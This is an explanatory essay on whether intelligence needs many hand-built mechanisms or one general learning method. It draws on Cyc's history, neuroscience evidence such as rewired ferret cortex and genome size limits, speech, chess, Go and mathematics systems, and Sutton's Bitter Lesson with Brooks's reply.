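Lenat and Feigenbaum preferred knowledge to faster computers because knowledge can greatly reduce the number of paths a program has to search. A search with ten options at each of twelve steps has a trillion paths. A machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. A rule that leaves three plausible options at each step reduces the trillion paths to 531,441. Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, where a big enough constant speed-up could be sufficient.

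Specific knowledge has a weakness that Lenat and Feigenbaum called brittleness. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. People avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge, or on analogies with distant subjects. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can think of it as plumbing and look for leaks. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore wanted to give one program all the common sense that people take for granted, and they hoped that fewer than a million entries would be enough. One estimate behind this figure, which they credit to Minsky, was based on four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which makes 800,000 with their figure of 200,000 hours before the age of 21. They expected the job to take a decade, 200 person-years of work and about $50 million, and Lenat had already started on it with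 Cyc.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's design is, surprisingly, a rather neat one. Minsky wanted many different mechanisms, but they proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure. They treated strategies for reasoning as pieces of knowledge, all of which one standard program could apply. If they were right, the variety that Minsky saw in the mind could lie entirely in its content. A neat can accept that kind of variety, but the question of how the content gets into the machine remains.

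Lenat and Feigenbaum were sure that a program could not get its knowledge by learning, at least to begin with. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who wanted the world to be simpler than it is. They argued that a program that knows little learns slowly, so people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. After that, reading would become the faster way to add more, and eventually the program could make discoveries of its own. They also thought that text leaves out the knowledge a beginner needs. In one of their examples, Napoleon died on St Helena and Wellington was saddened. A reader knows that Wellington heard the news and outlived Napoleon, but neither fact is in the text.

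Pretraining skipped the handwritten stage and began with the reading. It can pick up unstated facts because they affect what people write next. A network that gives a low probability to Wellington dying before Napoleon will predict the rest of the story better, and training on billions of sentences provides many such corrections. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a learner that starts with little learns slowly, and a language model has to read far more text than any person could. They underestimated how much text and computation would become available to make up for this. Their knowledge principle has held up well, since much of a language model's ability comes from an enormous store of particular facts and techniques, but they were wrong to conclude that people would have to enter that knowledge by hand.

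### Why a working mind becomes messy

Any system that stores a great deal of knowledge also faces a problem that Aaron Sloman raised in the thread by Engelson and colleagues. If the system observes only part of a changing world and saves its conclusions for reuse, errors will build up for as long as it runs. Suppose a delivery company's planning program stores the belief that a bridge is open, along with forty journey times that depend on it. When the bridge closes, correcting the belief leaves the forty journey times wrong. The program could record what each conclusion depends on, but those records take up space and time, and when several beliefs conflict it must still choose which to give up.

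One of Sloman's premises is that detecting contradictions in a large store of beliefs is intractable. Checking the beliefs in pairs is not enough. "The shop opens on Monday or Tuesday", "it is closed on Monday" and "it is closed on Tuesday" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The store is consistent if some combination of true and false for the underlying facts makes every belief true, and 300 yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The standard form of the problem is 3-SAT, in which each belief lists up to three simple statements or their negations, at least one of which must be true.

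Until October 2026 many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It held that, for some constant *c* above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes a number of steps that, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, is at most

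2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. Because the fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the total eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently, with a core algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input.

Sloman's premise can therefore no longer rest on the assumption that the time must grow as 2^(*cn*). But the new algorithm is still much slower than one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of *n*. Nobody knows such an algorithm for 3-SAT, and one exists only if P = NP, which remains an open question. Fortnow strongly believes that P and NP are different but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a related result from November 2026, Anthropic's proof that the algebraic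 counterparts of P and NP are different. Stated accurately, the premise is that no known method is guaranteed to find every contradiction in a large store of beliefs in a reasonable time, and that if P ≠ NP, no such method exists in the usual sense of "reasonable".

The refutation also makes no difference to a practical system. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction in the formula is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls only to one half for 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every combination for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

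If the beliefs can also include unrestricted statements using "every" and "some", no algorithm can decide in every case whether they are consistent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the result holds whether or not P equals NP.

All these results concern worst-case guarantees, so they support Sloman less than they may seem to. Practical programs for 3-SAT often solve problems with a million variables. They guess values until they reach a contradiction, work out which guesses caused it, and add a rule against repeating that combination. Fortnow expects the new algorithm never to beat them, and points out that P ≠ NP does not rule out programs that work well on the problems people care about. Minsky had similarly complained in 1990 that theories of computational difficulty pay too much attention to the worst cases.

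However, Sloman's conclusion does not depend on the worst case. Even a system that could find every contradiction instantly would not notice that the bridge closed this morning if nobody told it, because neither its belief that the bridge is open nor the forty journey times would contradict anything it knows. Incomplete information and saved conclusions would be enough to produce the mess even if P equaled NP.

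Lenat and Feigenbaum tolerated inconsistency among a program's beliefs, requiring only that closely related ones agree. They treated a contradiction as little worse than an ordinary dead end, from which the program backs up and tries something else. Physicists similarly worked for decades with inconsistent wave and particle models of light.

Sloman's argument applies to any system with limited time and information, whatever method produced it. A logical database, a trained network with a file of notes and a collection of handwritten modules would all become messy with use. The mess in a mature mind, including a human one, is therefore poor evidence that many separate methods built that mind. Sloman liked neat theories and wished for neat systems, but in a 1989 debate he was less hopeful about neat systems than his fellow AI researcher Alan Bundy. He suspected that the growing mess is one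 reason people aren't immortal, since it is easier to start again with a relatively uncluttered mind than to keep patching an old one.

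## The brain as evidence for either side

Sloman's argument explains the mess that builds up during a lifetime, but a brain already has a great deal of structure before it learns anything. The human brain is the one system everybody agrees has general intelligence, so scruffies and neats have both looked to its structure for support.

### Many parts or one repeated circuit

Minsky thought that AI researchers should take their cue from biology, not physics. He credited the brain's abilities to thousands of specialised subsystems, and guessed that many of them exist mainly to stop the others from going wrong. He also called each part a kludge, an engineer's word for an improvised fix added without an overall plan. As evidence, he pointed to the index of any large neuroscience textbook, which lists hundreds of parts that do different things. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A long list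 of parts supports the scruffies only if the parts work in different ways, and parts with different jobs may work in much the same way.

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, suggested that the neocortex has many basic operations, like the instruction set of a microprocessor. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which has six layers of cells and is central to perception, planning and language. Neuroscientists had spent forty years looking for a single computation that the whole sheet repeats, and they still did not agree on what it was. Marcus and colleagues offered a provisional list of ten operations. One was variable binding, attaching a temporary value to a placeholder, as when "dog" is the subject of one sentence and "cat" is the subject of the next. They described four rival theories of how neurons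 might do this, so the list was closer to a research plan than to a set of discoveries.

They also collected measurements of how areas differ. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, have up to 23 times as many spines (the tiny bumps where a cell receives signals) as cells in the primary visual cortex. They are also more likely to connect back to one another, and they stay active longer after a stimulus ends. The two areas have different mixtures of inhibitory cells, and some genes are much more active in the primary sensory areas than elsewhere. A neat could reply that these are different settings of one design, but nobody knows how much the settings can change before the computation becomes a different one.

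The neat reading goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In a 1978 essay, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex, nor anything intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. On this view, every area contains much the same local circuit, and its function depends on what it is connected to. Mountcastle was more cautious in a 1997 review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, which says that the repeated modules have a basic similarity within any one large division but may differ between divisions in their cells, their connections and even their way of processing.

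### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

If Mountcastle was right, an area of cortex that receives a different kind of input should take on a different function. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in newborn ferrets by cutting off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew there instead, and the thalamus sent visual signals along its usual route to the primary auditory cortex, which the researchers had not touched.

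Cells in a normal visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, and at certain points, called pinwheels, all the angles meet. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same kind of map in the rewired auditory cortex. Its cells were as sharply tuned to angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and its patches of similar cells were larger. The long-range connections between patches were partway between the normal auditory pattern and the normal visual one.

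Sur's group also tested whether a rewired ferret sees a light or hears it. They rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, then trained the animal to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light shown to the normal half (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). When they showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, describe follow-up tests. Destroying the ordinary visual pathway on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex nearly eliminated the response to light and left the response to sound intact. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although the rewired pathway resolved less detail than a normal one.

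This is strong evidence that one kind of cortex can learn to handle two senses, but much weaker evidence that cortex can learn anything. Marcus and colleagues pointed out that the visual and auditory areas may share a design for recognising patterns, and that the fibres grew into place partly by following chemical signals common to both systems. By 2014 nobody had reported sending visual input to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, and in 2023 Makin and Krakauer still called the likely result an open question. Sur's group had concluded only that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

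Brain injuries suggest similar limits. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lasting disabilities, which would be surprising if any piece of young cortex could take over any job. Some babies who lose the language areas of the left hemisphere do go on to speak normally, and brain scans then show language activity in the matching areas of the right hemisphere. Those areas are already active during language in people without injuries, so they are taking on more of a job they partly did before.

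### What recent studies add

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that cells with similar responses are more likely to connect. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) confirmed this for 706 connected pairs of cells, by comparing them with pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. A learning rule might explain such patterns. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025), researchers trained an artificial network to predict its next visual input, and it developed wiring like that of the mouse. This is encouraging for neats, because language models are also pretrained to predict what comes next. But all three studies concern vision, and the modelling paper says that the extent to which cortical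 circuits follow one stereotype "remains an enduring question".

Other recent work has found differences between cortical areas that arise early. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) mapped more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the human fetal cortex. Most areas blended gradually into their neighbours, but by the twentieth week of pregnancy a sharp boundary already separated the primary and secondary visual areas, too early for visual experience to have caused it. In adults, according to *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization* (2025), the primary sensory and motor areas differ most from the rest of the cortex. The ferret experiments moved input from one primary sensory area to another, so they are a poor guide to what the remaining areas could learn.

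The evidence fits a common plan with substantial local variations better than it fits either a single identical circuit or hundreds of unrelated ones. Asked about a universal cortical algorithm on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, Adam Marblestone, one of Marcus's co-authors in 2014, said "we don't know". He suggested that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into its loss functions, which differ between areas and switch on at different stages of development. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with little knowledge, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards.

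If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, the brain uses a fairly neat learning method to pursue a scruffy set of objectives. An engineer who copied it would need only one learning procedure but might have to put a good deal of work into writing dozens of separate loss functions.

### What fits in a genome

A genome has a limited size, and this limits how much of a brain can be specified in advance. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, did the calculation for people. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the total is at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

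10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a tiny roundworm has 302 neurons and a genome large enough to hold the list of their connections about 2,000 times.

| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Most the genome can hold | 200 million bits | 6 billion bits |
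| Full list of connections | about 90,000 bits | about 3.7 million billion bits |
| Result | Fits easily | About 600,000 times too long |

The conclusion would hold even if the human estimate were far off. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per connection, and the list is still about 17,000 times too long.

The genome therefore can't contain a human wiring diagram, and most of the detail in an adult brain has to come from experience, chance and rules of growth. This supports the neats on where a mind gets its content. But a newborn brain could still have innate structure, because short rules can specify large structures, as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" does for a grid of any size.

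Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compact rules could also specify a skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, alongside a "genome" network with about 2,000. The small network took the labels of any two units in the large one and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Eventually, the small network could produce a large one that classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for ordinary training. Even when they compressed the weights about 1,000-fold, the newly built network got 79% right.

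The encoded skill was narrow. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. A small genome can thus encode the kind of special-purpose ability that scruffies expect. Animals have many such abilities. One of Zador's examples is deer mice, whose burrows differ in shape between species. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

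The genome's size limit doesn't rule out hundreds of kludges either. At 50 characters a line, 750 megabytes can hold 15 million lines of code, and one per cent of that is still 150,000 lines. The genome argument shows that people must learn most of what they know, but leaves open how many different mechanisms they use to learn it.

### Evolution as a single method

A single procedure, natural selection, produced the brain. It varies what exists and keeps what reproduces, and no engineer designed vision and language separately. This is the best evidence that a single method can be sufficient, even if the result isn't uniform. Minsky had conceded this, but thought that a search through octillions of lives was too vast to repeat.

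Bigger computers have not made such a repetition possible. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations is large even in 2026, yet it would provide only one operation for every ten of those octillion (10²⁷) lives. Simulating a single insect for a day would take vastly more than one operation.

But the size of the search is a poor measure of how hard the result was to find. Everything natural selection passes on through the human genome fits into 6 billion bits. If evolution took an octillion lives to find them, it used more than 10¹⁷ lives per bit. Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial, so it needs far fewer. Zador suggested that training artificial networks could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning", because it has to replace both evolution and childhood learning. In 2019 he thought such networks could not approach a four-year-old in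 language, reasoning or common sense, and he doubted that scaling them up would be enough. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and many kinds of reasoning, with far fewer than an octillion trials, though they had the advantage of learning from human writing.

Minsky's reply is therefore correct about evolution but does not rule out a single learning method. It is stronger for skills that animals learn by acting in the world. Evolution had the whole planet as its testing ground, but developers have to build simulations or run robots, and creating a new environment for each kind of skill would again be separate work.

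Zador also argued that general intelligence is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine structured like the brain could match it. An aeroplane flies faster than any bird, he noted, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish. Nilsson took the opposite view in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that even if the brain is a kludge, computer intelligences don't have to be. Evolution could only modify the animals it already had, so some of the results are accidents of that history. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a hole in them, which causes a blind spot. Camera makers put the wiring behind the sensor. Likewise, even if the brain turned out to be tidy and Mountcastle was right about every area of the cortex, engineers could still build a working mind out of a thousand different programs.

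## Hand-built systems against general learning methods

Since the 1970s, engineers have built intelligent systems both by hand and with general learning methods, sometimes for the same task in the same years. Their record gives more direct evidence than the brain does, because it shows how much human work each new task required and whether that amount fell over time.

### Cyc's forty years

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium of American computer companies in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, together with the common sense that its writers took for granted. A few researchers would encode one article of each of about 400 kinds, and lightly trained staff would encode the rest, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. At a paragraph per person per day, the staff would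 need about 150 person-years.

The plan included a clear test, which was whether new articles would come to need fewer new common-sense entries. In 1985 an average article needed dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles, because later articles would reuse entries written for earlier ones. People would do all the work by hand, but the work for each new task would become small, as neats also hoped.

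One of the first articles was about coke, the fuel. The researchers encoded what the article stated, then looked for what it left out, such as that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a fuel stores energy for release at another time or place, and that people run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its ingredients. They then moved each fact up to the most general concept it applied to. Almost everything they had written about irrigation ended up under "transporting", so when they came to the water cycle, they could quickly describe rain as another kind of transporting.

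Even short sentences took some thought to enter into Cyc, because each possible meaning needed a separate kind of entry. When an article stated that grebes have small wings, the researchers found six possible meanings, such as small compared with a metre stick, small for a water bird, or small compared with the grebe's other parts. The writer meant that the wings are small in proportion to the body, by the standards of water birds.

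Cyc deduced conclusions from its entries. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes a prototype that looked for mistakes in databases. If a staff record gave a birth date in 1970 and a hiring date in 1965, Cyc could flag it, because nobody can start a job before being born. But its conclusions depended on the quality of the entries. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had left out the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

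By 1995 Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and contained a million handwritten assertions about 100,000 concepts. General rules greatly reduced the number of assertions people had to write. For example, Cyc included about a thousand occupations, which make nearly 500,000 pairs, and one rule covered almost all of the pairs by treating two occupations as separate unless one is a kind of the other.

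Cyc's reasoning machinery became more specialised. Lenat gave up looking for a single treatment of time, space or causality and used many small theories, each valid in its own context. Cyc had two specialised inference engines in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, with a general theorem prover to fall back on. By 2007 its developers had noticed that Cyc ran faster with the most general engine switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off for good. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected one standard program to be enough to apply all the knowledge, but general deduction was too slow to be useful on a store of that size.

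Lenat called the handwritten stage priming the knowledge pump, and he kept moving the date at which reading would take over.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The encyclopedia and the common sense behind it, in about ten years | The team turned to the unstated knowledge and had a million assertions by 1995 |
| About 1990 | Cyc learns mainly by reading from 1994 or 1995 | It did not |
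| 1995 | High hopes for learning and language understanding within ten years | People still entered or checked most of the knowledge |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything people know by 2011 | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described its move into business. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors seeking patients for a study could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc would turn this into a database query and explain its choices. Lenat later said that the clinic's system had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This is the best evidence that the shared store reduced the work for a new task. Still, 120,000 assertions is a lot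 of work to answer one hospital department's questions, and other companies sold similar services without a store of common sense.

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that building Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and produced about 30 million assertions. The cost is uncertain, because Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, reports spending $100 million in the first decade, while press figures from 2002 put the total until then at $60 million. The person-years are more informative. Cyc's developers added the first million assertions at about 10,000 per person-year and the next 29 million at about 15,000, so knowledge became easier to add, but far more slowly than the plan required.

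Outsiders could never test Cyc properly. It never competed on public benchmarks, and in 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to its approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Its failure is therefore better evidence against using handwritten knowledge to get a machine to start learning than against the value of the knowledge. Wolfram had built a large store of computable knowledge himself. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but questioned how to encode and use it.

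### Speech recognition

The first well-funded contest between the two approaches took place in speech recognition. From 1971 to 1976 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid several groups to build systems that could understand connected sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, with errors in fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University entered two systems.

Hearsay-II used separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, and each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard" where the others could use them. Cyc's inference engines later worked together in the same way. In Harpy, a program instead combined the grammar and the pronunciations in advance into one network of about 15,000 states. Every complete path through the network was a permitted sentence. To recognise a recording, Harpy searched for the path whose expected sounds fitted best, and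 at each moment kept only the paths that were close to the best so far.

Harpy correctly interpreted 95% of its test sentences. Hearsay-II scored 91% with the same grammar, though on only 22 sentences. Two systems from other groups correctly interpreted fewer than half of theirs, but their tasks were harder. In one of those tasks, about 195 words could come next at a typical point in a sentence, compared with 33 in Harpy's.

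Sutton (2019) is not quite right to count this competition, in *The Bitter Lesson*, as a win for statistical methods based on hidden Markov models. Harpy took the idea of a single network from Dragon, an earlier hidden Markov system at Carnegie Mellon, but it dropped Dragon's transition probabilities and used a handwritten grammar and pronunciations. Harpy's uniform search narrowly beat a set of specialist modules, but both systems relied on handwritten knowledge.

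Learning from data won over the following decade, first at IBM and then elsewhere. The statistical systems choose the word sequence *W* that makes this product largest:

*P*(sounds | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor is the probability of the recorded sounds if the speaker said *W*, and the second is the probability that anyone would say *W*. "Write a letter" and "right a letter" sound the same, so the first factor is the same for both. But "write a letter" is far more common in text, so its second factor is higher, and a program can choose it without a rule about verbs. The program can estimate both factors from examples.

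These systems still needed handwork. Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, could recognise speech from people it had not been trained on. On a vocabulary of 997 words, it got 96% of words right with a restrictive grammar and 71% with none. Lee used hidden Markov models but added specialist knowledge, including separate models of how people pronounce short words such as "the". Deep learning later made most of these additions unnecessary. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts and needed no pronunciation dictionary. The handwork for each language fell at every step, while data and compute increased enormously.

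### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls that many computer-chess researchers took the result badly, having tried to give programs a human understanding of the game and thinking that brute force had no wider use. But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its evaluation function, which scored positions at the end of each line of search, had about 8,000 adjustable features, many of them built into special chips. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. Its win supported search over imitating human thought, but Deep Blue did not learn chess by itself.

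DeepMind removed human knowledge from its Go programs in stages. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves in 30 million positions from human games. The next year, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi. For chess it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's AI chips. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the best conventional programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won while examining only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, because its network was much better at choosing which lines to examine. Its designers supplied the rules, the search procedure and a way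 of encoding each game's board and moves, but no openings or handwritten judgement of what makes a position good.

Stockfish's developers responded by adopting learned evaluation, which AlphaZero did better. In 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and by early 2024 they had released a version with no handwritten evaluation. Stockfish has been the strongest or nearly the strongest engine for most of the years since 2020. Its search still uses many chess-specific shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves. People invent these shortcuts and test each one over thousands of games on volunteers' computers. The best chess engines therefore combine learned evaluation with a search that people have refined for years. AlphaZero's method is more general than Stockfish's, which can't play Go, but a chess engine doesn't need that generality.

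### Understanding language

In 1995, Lenat gave examples of ambiguous sentences that he thought statistics couldn't resolve. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". He argued that a program can tell who "they" are only if it already knows something about police and demonstrators.

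Researchers later turned sentences like these into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, partly to expose programs that relied on shallow word statistics. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, a pretrained language model further trained on similar questions got about 90% on the original 273 questions, close to human performance. Some of its success came from clues in the wording. Researchers had removed many such clues from a larger set, on which the same model scored 79% and people 94%. Later models closed most of that gap, and current ones handle Lenat's examples easily.

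Large language models had far more text to learn from than Cyc's staff could have typed. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions takes ten words of English, they amount to 300 million words. A large model may train on more than ten trillion words, over 30,000 times as many. Most of that text is repetitive or unrelated to common sense, but nobody had to decide in advance which facts mattered or what each ambiguous sentence meant.

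Commercial translation went through the same stages as speech. Google's service used Systran's handwritten rules until 2007, then statistics on phrases in translated documents, and neural networks from 2016. General language models now also translate, although few of their developers set out to build a translator.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the newest case, and the change from specialised to general systems took only about two years. Three results from olympiads, competitions for the best school students, show how much of each system its developers built specifically for mathematics.

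| System | Result | Made for mathematics | Human work on each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | 25 of 30 past geometry problems | A deduction engine for geometry and 100 million generated examples | Translation into a special geometry language |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score | Training on tens of millions of formal problems, plus a geometry engine | Translation into formal languages, mainly Lean |
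| General reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score | Some mathematical training material | None beyond giving the question |

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and was rewarded when the proof checker Lean accepted its proofs. The learning procedure was general, but it relied on a specialized environment in which a computer could check every answer. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

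The 2025 models worked within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. They came from the same families as the models people use for programming or writing letters, though Google DeepMind had given its version a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system that the company Harmonic built around Lean, also solved five of the six problems that year. The general models had matched a specialised system, even though their developers had not built a separate system for olympiad problems.

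The comparison moved from competitions to mathematical research in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The results came from many branches of mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs. Genewein and colleagues list several other results from the same period, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

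Writing a single prompt for an open problem takes very little human work, much less than translating an olympiad question into Lean, but the prompt doesn't show how much mathematics the developers put into training. Mathematics also suits general learning methods unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. The case strongly supports the claim that one system can work across the whole of mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can check the answer.

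### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, before most of the results in language and mathematics. He argued that researchers often build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but in the long run stops helping and even gets in the way. In his account, the breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted the losing approach to succeed.

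Sutton thinks the main cause is that computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and that the compute in the largest training runs has recently grown by about four times a year. If a rival program without the team's built-in knowledge needs 100 times the compute to match it, the rival will catch up in about 11 years at the first rate and a little over three at the second.

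This calculation assumes that the first team's program doesn't improve. If it can use the new computers equally well, it keeps its hundredfold advantage. Sutton must therefore also claim that handwritten knowledge makes a system worse at using more compute. He concedes that adding knowledge and using more compute need not conflict, but says that in practice they do, because time spent on one isn't spent on the other and because the knowledge makes programs complicated. The chess engines support him on evaluation, where Stockfish's developers had to delete the handwritten part to improve further, but not on search, where people's shortcuts still help on faster machines.

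Like the scruffies, Sutton thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex," and he tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Minsky held a similar view but concluded that people must design many mechanisms, whereas Sutton concluded that people can't write down so much complexity and should build only the methods that discover it. Cyc fits Sutton's conclusion better, because its builders were still adding assertions after reaching 30 million.

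### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who had himself long criticised hand-built models of the world, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The image-labelling networks that had made deep learning famous were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. People had chosen this design because a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the frame. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computation.

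Brooks's second example was a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network took for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they can recognise red in almost any light. Developers could teach a network the same thing with enough labelled pictures, but Brooks objected that choosing and labelling them would build in human knowledge just as surely as writing a program for colour. He called leaving out this work "sleight of hand". People also had to design a suitable network for most new problems, and he thought a fair comparison should count the total cost, including electricity.

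Later work on vision partly supports both Brooks and Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers tried transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on images. They cut each picture into small squares and left out most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. With about a million training images, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks. With 300 million, they did slightly better. Built-in knowledge helped a lot when data were limited, as Brooks expected, but the advantage disappeared with enough data, as Sutton expected.

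Brooks's argument about network design has weakened for another reason. In 2019 each kind of problem usually had its own design, but developers have since used transformers for text, images, speech, proteins and much else. Designing the transformer took plenty of ingenuity, but people had to do most of that work only once. The work on data has not changed in the same way, and how much of it current systems still involve is a separate question.

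Brooks also worried that computing would stop getting cheaper. He wrote that some computer architects thought the doubling time for a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Progress on individual chips did become harder, but so far better hardware and much larger budgets have kept total compute growing quickly. Brooks gets more support from a figure that Genewein and colleagues report. Improved algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, twice the yearly gain from hardware, mostly through many small improvements, nearly all made by people. Sutton's essay credits progress mostly to cheaper computation, and this figure suggests that researchers deserve a good share of the credit. But they mainly improved general methods, which is the kind of ingenuity Sutton recommends.

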